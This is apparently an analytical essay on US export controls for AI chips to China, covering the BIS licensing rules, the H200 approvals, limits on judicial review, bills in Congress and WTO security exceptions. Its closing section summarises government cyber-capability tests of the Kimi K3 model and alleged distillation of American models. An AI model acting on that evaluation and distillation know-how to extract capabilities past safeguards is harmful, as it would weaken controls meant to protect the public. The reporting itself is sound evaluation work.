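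Under ECRA (section 4815 of the U.S. Code), BIS must refuse an export that would significantly harm the American defence industrial base, whatever the buyer intends. The applicant must supply the information for assessing that harm.

### How the review policies differ

An application goes through the same steps whatever the review policy. The policy matters most when officials have completed those steps and still cannot tell whether the buyer will misuse the product. They should then grant the licence under a presumption of approval and refuse it under a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review leaves such cases to their judgement.

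BIS sometimes applies opposite presumptions to the same product in the same country. Under *Regional stability*, the section of the federal regulations that governs AI chips, high-bandwidth memory bound for China gets a presumption of approval if neither the recipient nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country, and a presumption of denial otherwise. An American company's factory in Shanghai and a Chinese company next door could therefore order the same memory and face opposite burdens of proof. Even when officials review applications case by case, as they do for some other controlled goods, they "generally" look favourably on an application unless there is evidence that the export would contribute significantly to destabilising a region.

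None of these policies states how much evidence it takes to overcome a presumption. Approval rates give some idea, but are easy to misread. Shepardson reports that the government approved 69.9% of applications involving China in the 2022 budget year. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS approved about two thirds (2,641 of 3,934) of the applications from 2018 to 2023 that involved Chinese companies on the Entity List. By value, it approved only 38% ($335 billion of $880 billion), so the applications it did not approve were much larger on average.

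These rates do not show that a presumption of denial is weak. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) told Congress that its policies for some well-known listed companies "are not simply presumptions of denial", so the totals combine applications judged under different burdens of proof. Companies also tend not to apply for licences they expect the bureau to refuse, so a very strict presumption could still produce a high approval rate if only the safest cases were submitted.

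### The rule of 15 January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the US would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 and similar chips. The January rule put this into the regulations. To qualify for case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory, often limits how fast a chip can run a large model, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's weights.

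Nvidia rates the H200 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its newer Blackwell-generation B200 performs about 4,500 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 36,000.

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth, GB/s (limit 6,500) | Review policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
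| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The B200 fails both tests by a wide margin. BIS seems to have set the speed limit to fit AMD's chip, since a limit of 16,000 would have been high enough for the H200. Some members of Congress also wanted to write the Blackwell restriction into law. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) describes a bill that a committee approved that month, which would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years.

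The new policy covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. Chips that go straight from a Taiwanese factory to China still face a presumption of denial, and so do chips for a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. A Chinese company can therefore get a more favourable licence review for chips in Shenzhen than for the same chips in Malaysia.

An applicant also loses case-by-case review, and returns to the presumption of denial, unless it provides a long list of certifications or commits to providing them before export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule requires the exporter to show that the US has enough of the product, so that sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer for any of the exporter's advanced chips. The exporter must also certify that production for China will not take factory capacity that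 would otherwise be used to make similar or better chips for American users. This is awkward to prove because, although Nvidia can produce its order book, it can't easily show how TSMC would have used its production lines without the Chinese orders.

BIS also caps shipments to China at 50% of shipments to US customers. Its explanation of the rule measures this in units, while the regulation itself uses total TPP, but the two give the same answer for a single model with a single speed. If US customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. The count begins when the chip first went on sale to US customers, so a chip designed for China and never sold in the US has an allowance of zero. This stops Nvidia from repeating its earlier approach of building special models just under the performance limit. As a further safeguard, BIS's summary of the rule also requires the chip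 to have been on sale in the US when BIS published the rule, but the regulation does not repeat this requirement.

Several certifications concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and that no company on the Entity List is a party to the sale or will have remote access. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers, and name any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

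Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in the deal, and BIS can withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason. The tests confirm the chip's speed, memory and connections, which are probably the facts least in doubt. To judge how the buyer will use the chips, BIS depends much more on the buyer's own account, passed on by a company that wants the sale. BIS does promise to check relevant parts of the certifications routinely, and it can draw on intelligence.

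BIS estimated that the rule would bring in 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review. It put the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That looks low for nine certifications that cover factory capacity, remote users and building security.

### Licences without many shipments

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish normally confidential licensing records, as the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced. According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), BIS approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies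 had asked to ship. BIS had not necessarily refused the rest.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some approved buyers were added only after BIS approved their licences. That list is separate from the Entity List, and the January rule does not mention it. Still, the exporters had to certify that the chips were not for a military end user, and it's fair to ask what evidence persuaded BIS when the Pentagon had reached a different view.

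Two reports suggest the review was under strain. Tom's Hardware reported that BIS had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff and that the resulting delays appeared to be holding up H200 sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Case-by-case review does not formally favour approval or denial, but understaffing and pressure from Kessler may lead the office to favour one in practice.

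Few of the approved chips shipped at first. In late February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported. The released records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July Kessler still described the quantity that had reached mainland China and Hong Kong as very small, Quaggin wrote in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

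By August, H200 shipments to China needed a Chinese import licence as well as the American export licence. Beijing also granted its licences case by case, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, which describes the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in one quarter. But by mid-November it had stopped shipping them and left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

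The rule of 19 November 2026 appears not to have changed the January review policy for the H200, since none of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists affects it.

### Chips that count as restricted until someone shows otherwise

The November rule tightened a presumption that applies before anyone asks for a licence. Foundries such as TSMC make chips that other companies design, and may know little about a chip's purpose beyond what the customer discloses. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a, the most restricted category of AI chip, and are designed for data centres. A phone processor could therefore count as an AI chip until someone shows that it isn't.

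The 2025 rule offered several ways to rebut the presumption. One was for the chip's designer to be a company that BIS had approved or authorised. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company, which encloses the finished silicon and connects it to other parts, could attest that the chip had too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. The usual threshold was 30 billion. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule narrows the options for foundries and packaging companies that handle chips from designers BIS has not approved or authorised. Which options they lose depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based.

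This arrangement is sensible because the designer knows best what a chip is for, but a designer secretly working for a restricted customer is also the most likely to lie about it. BIS therefore wants evidence from someone it trusts, or from a physical property that someone else can check. This disadvantages honest designers without approved status, whose ordinary products start out under suspicion.

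### Whether the reversed burden fits the statute

ECRA's policy statement allows controls only to the extent necessary. When BIS refuses a licence under a presumption of denial, it establishes only that the applicant failed to persuade it, not that the refusal was necessary. If the policy statement applies to each decision, the presumption wrongly places the burden of proof on the applicant instead of BIS.

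The government answers, in effect, that it meets its burden earlier, when it sets the review policy. BIS told Congress in 2023 that the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy set this policy for each company on the Entity List on national security and foreign policy grounds, and that officials then judge applications under it. The same argument applies to chips. If the departments have good reason to think that a class of exports is dangerous and that they cannot reliably pick out the harmless ones, a presumption against the whole class may be necessary.

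This seems mostly right as a reading of the statute. Congress wrote of using "export controls", not of refusing individual licences, and it explicitly required applicants to supply the evidence on harm to the defence industrial base. If officials had to prove in advance what a particular Chinese data centre would do, they would rarely succeed. But the answer works only if the reasons for the general policy are good, and those BIS published in January 2026 were thin.

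BIS called the change necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)". In the bureau's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler added that controls should evolve with technology and that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This addresses the part of the policy statement about competitiveness. But BIS published no estimate of how much the H200 would add to China's military potential, the first consideration in the statute, and the only cost it quantified was the paperwork. BIS kept the licence requirement and attached new conditions to it, which weakens any reply that it owed fewer reasons because it was relaxing a control.

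The conditions about American supply are the hardest to fit into the statute. The 1979 act expressly allowed controls to protect the domestic economy from an "excessive drain of scarce materials", but ECRA's policy statement does not list that purpose. BIS defends the conditions on security grounds, arguing that they keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply, and protect factory capacity that American users need. That defence is reasonable for the 50% cap but weaker for the certification that no American order will be delayed, because the certification protects an advertising company's order as much as the Pentagon's.

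## When the government must justify a control to courts, Congress and other states

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most federal agencies to propose a regulation in public, invite comments and respond to the important ones. Anyone harmed by the finished rule can ask a court to strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious", so the agency must be able to defend its reasons to a judge. Congress exempted BIS from nearly all of these duties in *Administrative procedure* (2024), the section of ECRA at 50 U.S.C. § 4821. The main exception is that BIS must offer an exporter a formal hearing before fining it, though it can refuse the exporter a licence without one.

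The 1979 act had a similar exemption, which the National Academies described as unique among the major export control statutes. BIS often invites comments anyway, but it does not have to read them before it acts. In November 2026 it issued *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which put off a rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies for another two months. The public had already commented on that rule, but BIS wrote that it had not considered the comments and would do so in later rulemakings.

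### What a court will still hear

A seller can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out, even though the statute left dismissals to the agency's director. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a prosecution for unlicensed exports, a federal appeals court said the exemption in the 1979 act did not bar either kind of argument.

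Constitutional challenges to export controls are not easy to win. The Supreme Court held in 1904, in a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, so a company that never had a licence would struggle to argue that the government took something from it. A company has a stronger case if it already had something the government took away. In 2012 the President ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned American firm, to sell wind-farm projects it had bought near a US Navy site. An appeals court would not second-guess the security judgement, but it held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. An exporter whose licence BIS revoked halfway through a contract might be able to make a similar argument. Exporters could also claim that a charge on licensed sales is an unconstitutional export tax, or that software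 is protected speech. The Chinese customer, who on Mill's view has the real complaint about liberty, has the weakest case, because a foreign company with no presence in the United States generally has no constitutional rights to assert.

The argument that the government exceeded its powers has already failed once under ECRA. In 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the statute did not allow listings for human rights abuses. In 2022 an appeals court found it unlikely to win, because it had to show that the department had plainly violated a specific and mandatory prohibition. ECRA's policy statement, which uses terms such as "full consideration" and "extent necessary", is much too general to count as one. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim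 to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

Even when a court reaches the merits, it defers heavily to the government on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. It accepted the government's view that peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence, and did not insist on hard proof, although free speech was at stake. A judge who followed that reasoning would probably accept the argument of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that a chip sold to a Chinese games company can end up helping the army. Under BIS's *Judicial review of agency action*, the government may also give the court classified evidence that the company never sees.

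### Whether BIS should be this hard to sue

Defenders of the exemption usually argue that BIS works with secrets, has to act quickly and knows more than judges do. If officials had to explain in open court why they distrust a buyer, they might reveal who had informed on it. Advance notice of a control gives buyers time to stockpile, as BIS pointed out in 2023. A judge would also struggle to assess how much an H200 would help someone design a missile.

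These are good reasons for some insulation, but they don't justify an exemption this broad. BIS can already show classified evidence to a judge alone. The Administrative Procedure Act lets other agencies skip notice when they have good cause, and exempts foreign affairs functions from its rulemaking procedure, so BIS could often have moved fast without a special exemption. A judge doesn't need much expertise to notice that an agency gave no reasons, which is the most common failure that courts correct.

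Without judicial review, mistakes can go uncorrected and improper motives are hard to expose. Suppose BIS refuses a licence because the White House wants a concession from Beijing, but tells the applicant that the reason is national security. A court could ordinarily review whether the record supports that reason, but under ECRA it generally cannot, which leaves the applicant to appeal within the department that refused the licence.

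A better argument for the exemption than the familiar ones is that judicial review would lead BIS to approve doubtful sales. A refused exporter has every incentive to sue, but it is hard to see who could sue over a licence that BIS should have refused, since the risk falls on the public at large. Judges would therefore mostly correct wrongful refusals, and anyone worried about lax licensing would still have to go to Congress.

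### Blocking a sale in Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat chip sales to rivals much as US law treats arms sales. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. BIS would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing an H200 or similar chip for China, Russia or another "country of concern". Congress could block the sale in that time by passing a joint resolution. For chips above the H200's class, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, BIS would have to refuse every application, with no waiver. The same would apply to any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reached the notification threshold, so that Nvidia could not design a new chip to fall just below the refusal threshold.

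The two parts of the bill assign the burden of proof very differently. If Congress does nothing about an H200 licence, the sale can go ahead. To block it, Congress needs a joint resolution and either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. A President whose own officials want to approve the sale will not usually sign. Khawam reports that members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales and that none has blocked a sale. With Blackwell chips, by contrast, no evidence about the buyer would win approval, whereas a presumption of denial would let the applicant try to make a case.

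Khawam argues that the real oversight of arms sales happens before the formal notice, when the State Department consults the committees in confidence and usually holds back a sale if a senior member objects. That custom depends on goodwill, and in February 2025 the administration overrode a hold on $8 billion of arms for Israel. The custom may never develop for chips, since the bill is meant to restrain an administration that disagrees with it. The formal notice would still be useful without it. Congress published the records of 879,000 approved chips only in November 2026, nearly a year after the first approvals. Under the bill, its committees would have heard about each licence in advance.

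The House bill would also require "verifiable safeguards" that exported chips will not enhance a rival's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Read strictly, this comes close to requiring the seller to prove that something will not happen.

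David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, endorsed a social media post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority. The objection is weak because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the President controls exports mainly under statutes that Congress passed. Khawam's worry about the flat ban is more serious. A ban written into law can stay in force after the reasons for it have gone, because nobody repeals it, while a duty to notify can adapt to circumstances.

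The later drafts partly meet this worry with a time limit. A bipartisan Senate version followed on 30 April (FDD Action, 2026), and in July its lead sponsor announced that it had been included in the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By then negotiators had cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the final bill, which would also make BIS require licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House had not yet voted on it. The package still included the 30-day window to block other licences, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

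### Putting American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act, an earlier bill by the same senators, Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, would instead have required the seller to show that American demand had been met. According to Mondaq, a chipmaker seeking a licence for an advanced chip would have had to certify that it had first offered the chips to American buyers and had no backlog of American orders. This would have provided little evidence of what the foreign buyer might do with the chips.

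The main objection to the GAIN AI Act was that it would restrict even older chips that posed no threat to national security, as CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued. The bill's supporters could answer that compute is scarce, so every chip an American developer gets is one a Chinese developer does not, but that answer works only while the shortage lasts.

The Senate passed a defence bill containing the GAIN AI Act by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Sacks had already urged Republican senators to drop the Act, Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported, and Nvidia lobbied against it. Negotiators left it out of the final bill that December. It has not become law and is not one of the three chip measures in the 2026 defence bill. But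 BIS adopted much of the idea in the January 2026 rule's conditions about American supply.

Both bills would require reasons for allowing a sale, but neither would make BIS explain a refusal, so an exporter who thinks BIS is too strict would gain nothing from them.

### Controls that governments trade away

On 30 September 2025 BIS published the affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Without the rule, a listed company can often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The US government suspended the rule that November, until 9 November 2026, in return for relief from China's new limits on rare earths. BIS later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without mentioning the deal with China or giving any other reason.

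Khawam contrasts this period with the long-standing American position that security controls were not up for negotiation. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) presented Senate Democrats' pressure on President Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping, as the two leaders met in September 2026, as part of a wider fight over chip controls. ECRA requires controls to be necessary, so critics can argue that either the affiliates rule was necessary and the government should not have traded it away, or it was never necessary.

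A government's willingness to trade away an export control doesn't show that the control was unnecessary. Countries give up useful weapons under arms control treaties that they would keep without a treaty, because what a country needs depends on what its rival does. Rare earths go into missiles and fighter jets as well as cars, so the United States may have given up some security to gain more.

The rule for weighing refusal shows how this can happen. In the earlier example, if the cost of refusal is set at 1, the harm is 9, and refusal averts 30% of that harm. An official who put the probability of harm at 50% would expect the control to avert 0.5 × 0.3 × 9 = 1.35, which is more than the cost, and should impose it. If China then retaliates and the cost rises to 2, the same official should suspend the control, even if their estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

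A narrower version of the objection holds up. Retaliation was foreseeable, so the "full consideration" of economic impact that Congress asked for should have included it from the start. By suspending the rule for 14 months, officials also showed that they valued it less than what they got in return, and that they could accept the risk for at least that long. In such a trade, access to materials that weapons makers need is a security gain, but a share of Nvidia's revenue is at most a very indirect one. Trading away one control also gives a rival a reason to retaliate against the next.

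None of this proves that BIS wrote the affiliates rule to trade it away in negotiations, and the rule did close a real gap. A court that could review the rule would at least ask why the risk was urgent enough in September to act without notice but tolerable by November, whereas now nobody can make BIS answer that question.

### The order of proof in trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) law comes closer to a presumption of free sale than ECRA does. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids members to ban or restrict exports to one another through quotas, licences or any other measure except duties and taxes. Only governments can bring a complaint, so Nvidia could not use Article XI against the US government.

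The complaining state must first show a breach. This would be easy for AI chips, since a licence requirement with a presumption of denial is a restriction on exports. The burden then passes to the defending state, which must show that an exception applies. The relevant exception, Article XXI, lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations. These include action relating to goods traded directly or indirectly to supply a military establishment, and action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

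No panel had interpreted Article XXI until *Russia – Traffic in Transit* in 2019, as the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025) notes. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no authority to review a security measure. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. Armed conflict or a serious crisis between states would count, but ordinary political or economic differences would not.

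The rest of the test was easier to meet. Russia could define its own essential security interests, provided it did so in good faith and explained them well enough for the panel to see that they were genuine. A state has to explain more when its emergency is less like a war. The measures also had to have a plausible link to the emergency, which Mayer Brown (2019) calls a "relatively lax standard". The panel left it to Russia to decide whether the measures were necessary. Russia won even though it described its emergency only vaguely, because the conflict with Ukraine was common knowledge.

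The United States did worse in December 2022, when five WTO panels rejected its security defences. Four of them ruled on the steel and aluminium tariffs of President Trump's first term. The Third World Network reported that these panels did not find that the US had imposed the tariffs in time of war or another emergency in international relations, as the security exception requires. The fifth panel considered an American rule that goods from Hong Kong must be labelled "China", which the US defended by pointing to Beijing's crackdown on the territory. The panel's report concluded that the US "has not demonstrated" an emergency (WTO, 2022). In the panel's view, an emergency requires relations to have broken down or nearly so, and the United States was still trading with Hong Kong much as before.

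Washington rejects this kind of review entirely. USTR's *United States* (2022), a submission to the Hong Kong panel by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), argues that the words "which it considers necessary" leave everything to the state concerned, including whether one of the listed situations exists. USTR's *United States* (2021), an earlier submission to the same panel, argues that nobody can therefore find an invocation inconsistent with WTO rules. The wording supports letting the state judge what is necessary. It is harder to argue that the state may also decide for itself what counts as an emergency, because then the drafters need not have listed any situations. On the other hand, a government facing a real threat will not change course because three trade experts disagree, and a rule that members are sure to ignore may weaken the rest of the system.

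The American position has prevailed in practice. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* recounts that the US appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings and said it would seek an official interpretation of Article XXI. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the US blocked new appointments, so the rulings are not binding.

### China's complaint about the chip controls

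China began its own case, DS615, on 12 December 2022, two months after the first chip controls. It accused the US of applying the idea of national security too broadly, according to Kanth (2022), in *Trade*. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists claims under Article XI and several other provisions, including the GATT's rule against discriminating between members. A complaint opens with consultations, and the complainant may ask for a panel if these do not settle the dispute within 60 days. In February 2023, USTR answered requests from Taiwan and Russia to join the consultations, but said that the WTO cannot review national security issues. The case was still pending in early 2026, with no panel ruling.

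If a panel ever ruled on the controls, the United States would probably have trouble with the emergency test. US relations with China are tense, but the two presidents hold summits, and BIS has approved hundreds of thousands of AI chips for Chinese buyers. The US has also bargained over the controls, which makes them harder to present as a response to an emergency. The clause on military supply looks more promising, especially for sales to companies with known military ties. To defend restrictions on a whole country, the US would have to persuade the panel that military-civil fusion makes almost any Chinese buyer an indirect military supplier.

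China has reasons not to pursue the case. If it won, the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. A strict reading of Article XXI would also make it harder for China to defend its own limits on rare earths. Retaliation got the affiliates rule suspended within weeks, without China having to prove anything to a panel.

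## The security case for refusing to sell

The security case for refusing to sell AI chips to China depends on four claims: that more chips give China more compute, that more compute gives it better AI models or lets it run more copies of them, that these models give its government an advantage in war, spying, hacking or surveillance, and that the government uses this advantage to injure people. In the rule for weighing refusal, p is the probability that all four claims are true, so it falls quickly if several are doubtful. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, p is about 41%. If each has a 50% chance, p is about 6%. The claims are really matters of degree, since a few more chips make a model slightly better, but all four together can be unlikely even when each sounds plausible.

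### Four versions of the case

Three weeks before BIS issued the October 2022 rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind it. The US had long followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. For foundational technologies such as advanced chips, Sullivan said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". BIS's own explanation of the rule focused more on particular Chinese military uses, such as weapons design. The two arguments differ on which sales are dangerous. Selling chips to a shopping website is harmless if the danger is weapons design, but not if the danger is that China catches up in AI, because the website's owner may use them to train the next model.

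Sullivan also wanted to stop competitors from using American technology "against us or their own people". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has developed this third reason and added a fourth. Autocrats have so far needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that AI would remove that limit, and notes that China already uses AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs. His fourth reason is that denying chips to autocracies gives democracies a "buffer" of a few years that they can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully.

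| Version | What its supporters have to show | Control it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Deny particular military uses | This buyer is likely to supply a weapons, spying or hacking programme that needs the chips | Refusal to named buyers and for named uses |
| Keep a general lead | Less compute keeps a whole country's AI behind, and the lag makes other people safer | A limit on the compute reaching the country, whoever buys it |
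| Avoid complicity in repression | This buyer takes part in repression, whether or not refusal would stop it | Refusal to police, surveillance agencies and their suppliers |
| Buy time for safety | The lag exists, and the leading developers use it to be more careful | A temporary limit, together with safety rules at home |

US officials have never quite settled on one version of the security case. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that Biden told his staff to "use a scalpel" on the chip controls, but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more broadly. A Tokyo professor described the narrowest version, telling the magazine that Japan's controls were mainly meant to keep China from developing AI for military purposes.

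The advocates have their own interests. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and The Decoder reports that critics accuse it of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Sullivan is defending a policy he helped make. On the other side, Nvidia wants the sales. These interests are a reason to give more weight to the links that outsiders have measured, though they don't make anyone wrong.

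### What more compute buys

The first link is close to true by definition, leaving aside smuggled and rented chips. It's a little weaker than comparisons of single chips suggest, because a buyer can partly make up for slow chips by using more of them, if it can afford the electricity and connect the chips well.

Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates the second link with a simplified example. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds the same 20 percentage points. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document this pattern, known as scaling laws, when they worked at OpenAI. On these figures, a country's first hundred thousand chips improve its best model far more than another hundred thousand added to a stock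 of a million.

Researchers also keep reducing the compute needed for a given result, and Amodei guessed that it falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would match the rival's present model in log 10 / log 4 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months, without buying more chips. A developer with half the compute would need six months.

Opponents of the controls often conclude that falling AI costs make the controls pointless. Amodei replies that the leader benefits from lower costs too, and that companies spend the savings on training a better model. Each side is right about a different kind of harm. Some harms require only a fixed level of ability, such as software good enough to sort millions of recorded phone calls. Falling costs will make that affordable, and refusing to sell can only delay it. Other harms come from being behind, and falling costs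 don't close that gap if the leader keeps improving.

Chinese developers have themselves complained of a chip shortage. *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (Alperovitch, 2026), testimony to a House committee in April 2026, quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying that "our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips". According to the testimony, DeepSeek needs "twice the computing power" to match its foreign competitors' results. On Amodei's figures, that amounts to a lag of about six months.

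Alperovitch told the committee that "it all comes down to compute", and that China is not constrained by talent, data or cash. But Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the same hearing that Chinese developers, especially start-ups, are short of compute both because of the controls and because they have limited capital. A company that can't pay for chips would be short of them even without the controls, so the controls explain only part of the shortage.

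### Kimi K3 and the size of the gap

In July 2026 a new Chinese model made the second link look weaker. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* recounts that the research firm SemiAnalysis had just called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that it trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's benchmark ranking. The article also reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought the model had overturned the belief that China lagged by six to eight months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 beat both American models in a test of front-end coding,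 the part of a program that users see.

These rankings measure general usefulness, but the security case concerns narrower abilities, such as hacking. A week after the model's release, the British and American governments' testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench tests how well a model can build working attacks from 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models earn credit for each stage they reach, from crashing the program to running any code on the target, the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by China's GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). But Kimi K3 reached the final stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the most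 capable models reached it on 20, on average.

In the other test, the institutes put each model inside a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished it six or seven times in ten.

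UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wide. They also tested the American models with safeguards switched off, which is appropriate for measuring ability but overstates what an ordinary customer could do with them. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way through. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot has since published its weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so nobody can now recall the model.

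Kimi K3 comes close to frontier US models on general benchmarks but falls far behind on hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests the reason is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden administration, explains that a developer sends a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains on the replies, which saves much of the expense of doing the work itself. All three leading US developers have accused Chinese companies of distillation, and Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. The public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests, which would leave less hacking skill to copy.

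If that explanation is correct, Kimi K3 doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering, because Moonshot used the results of somebody else's compute. But chip controls alone would not be enough to protect a lead, since competitors could gain some of the same capabilities through the American developers' own websites.

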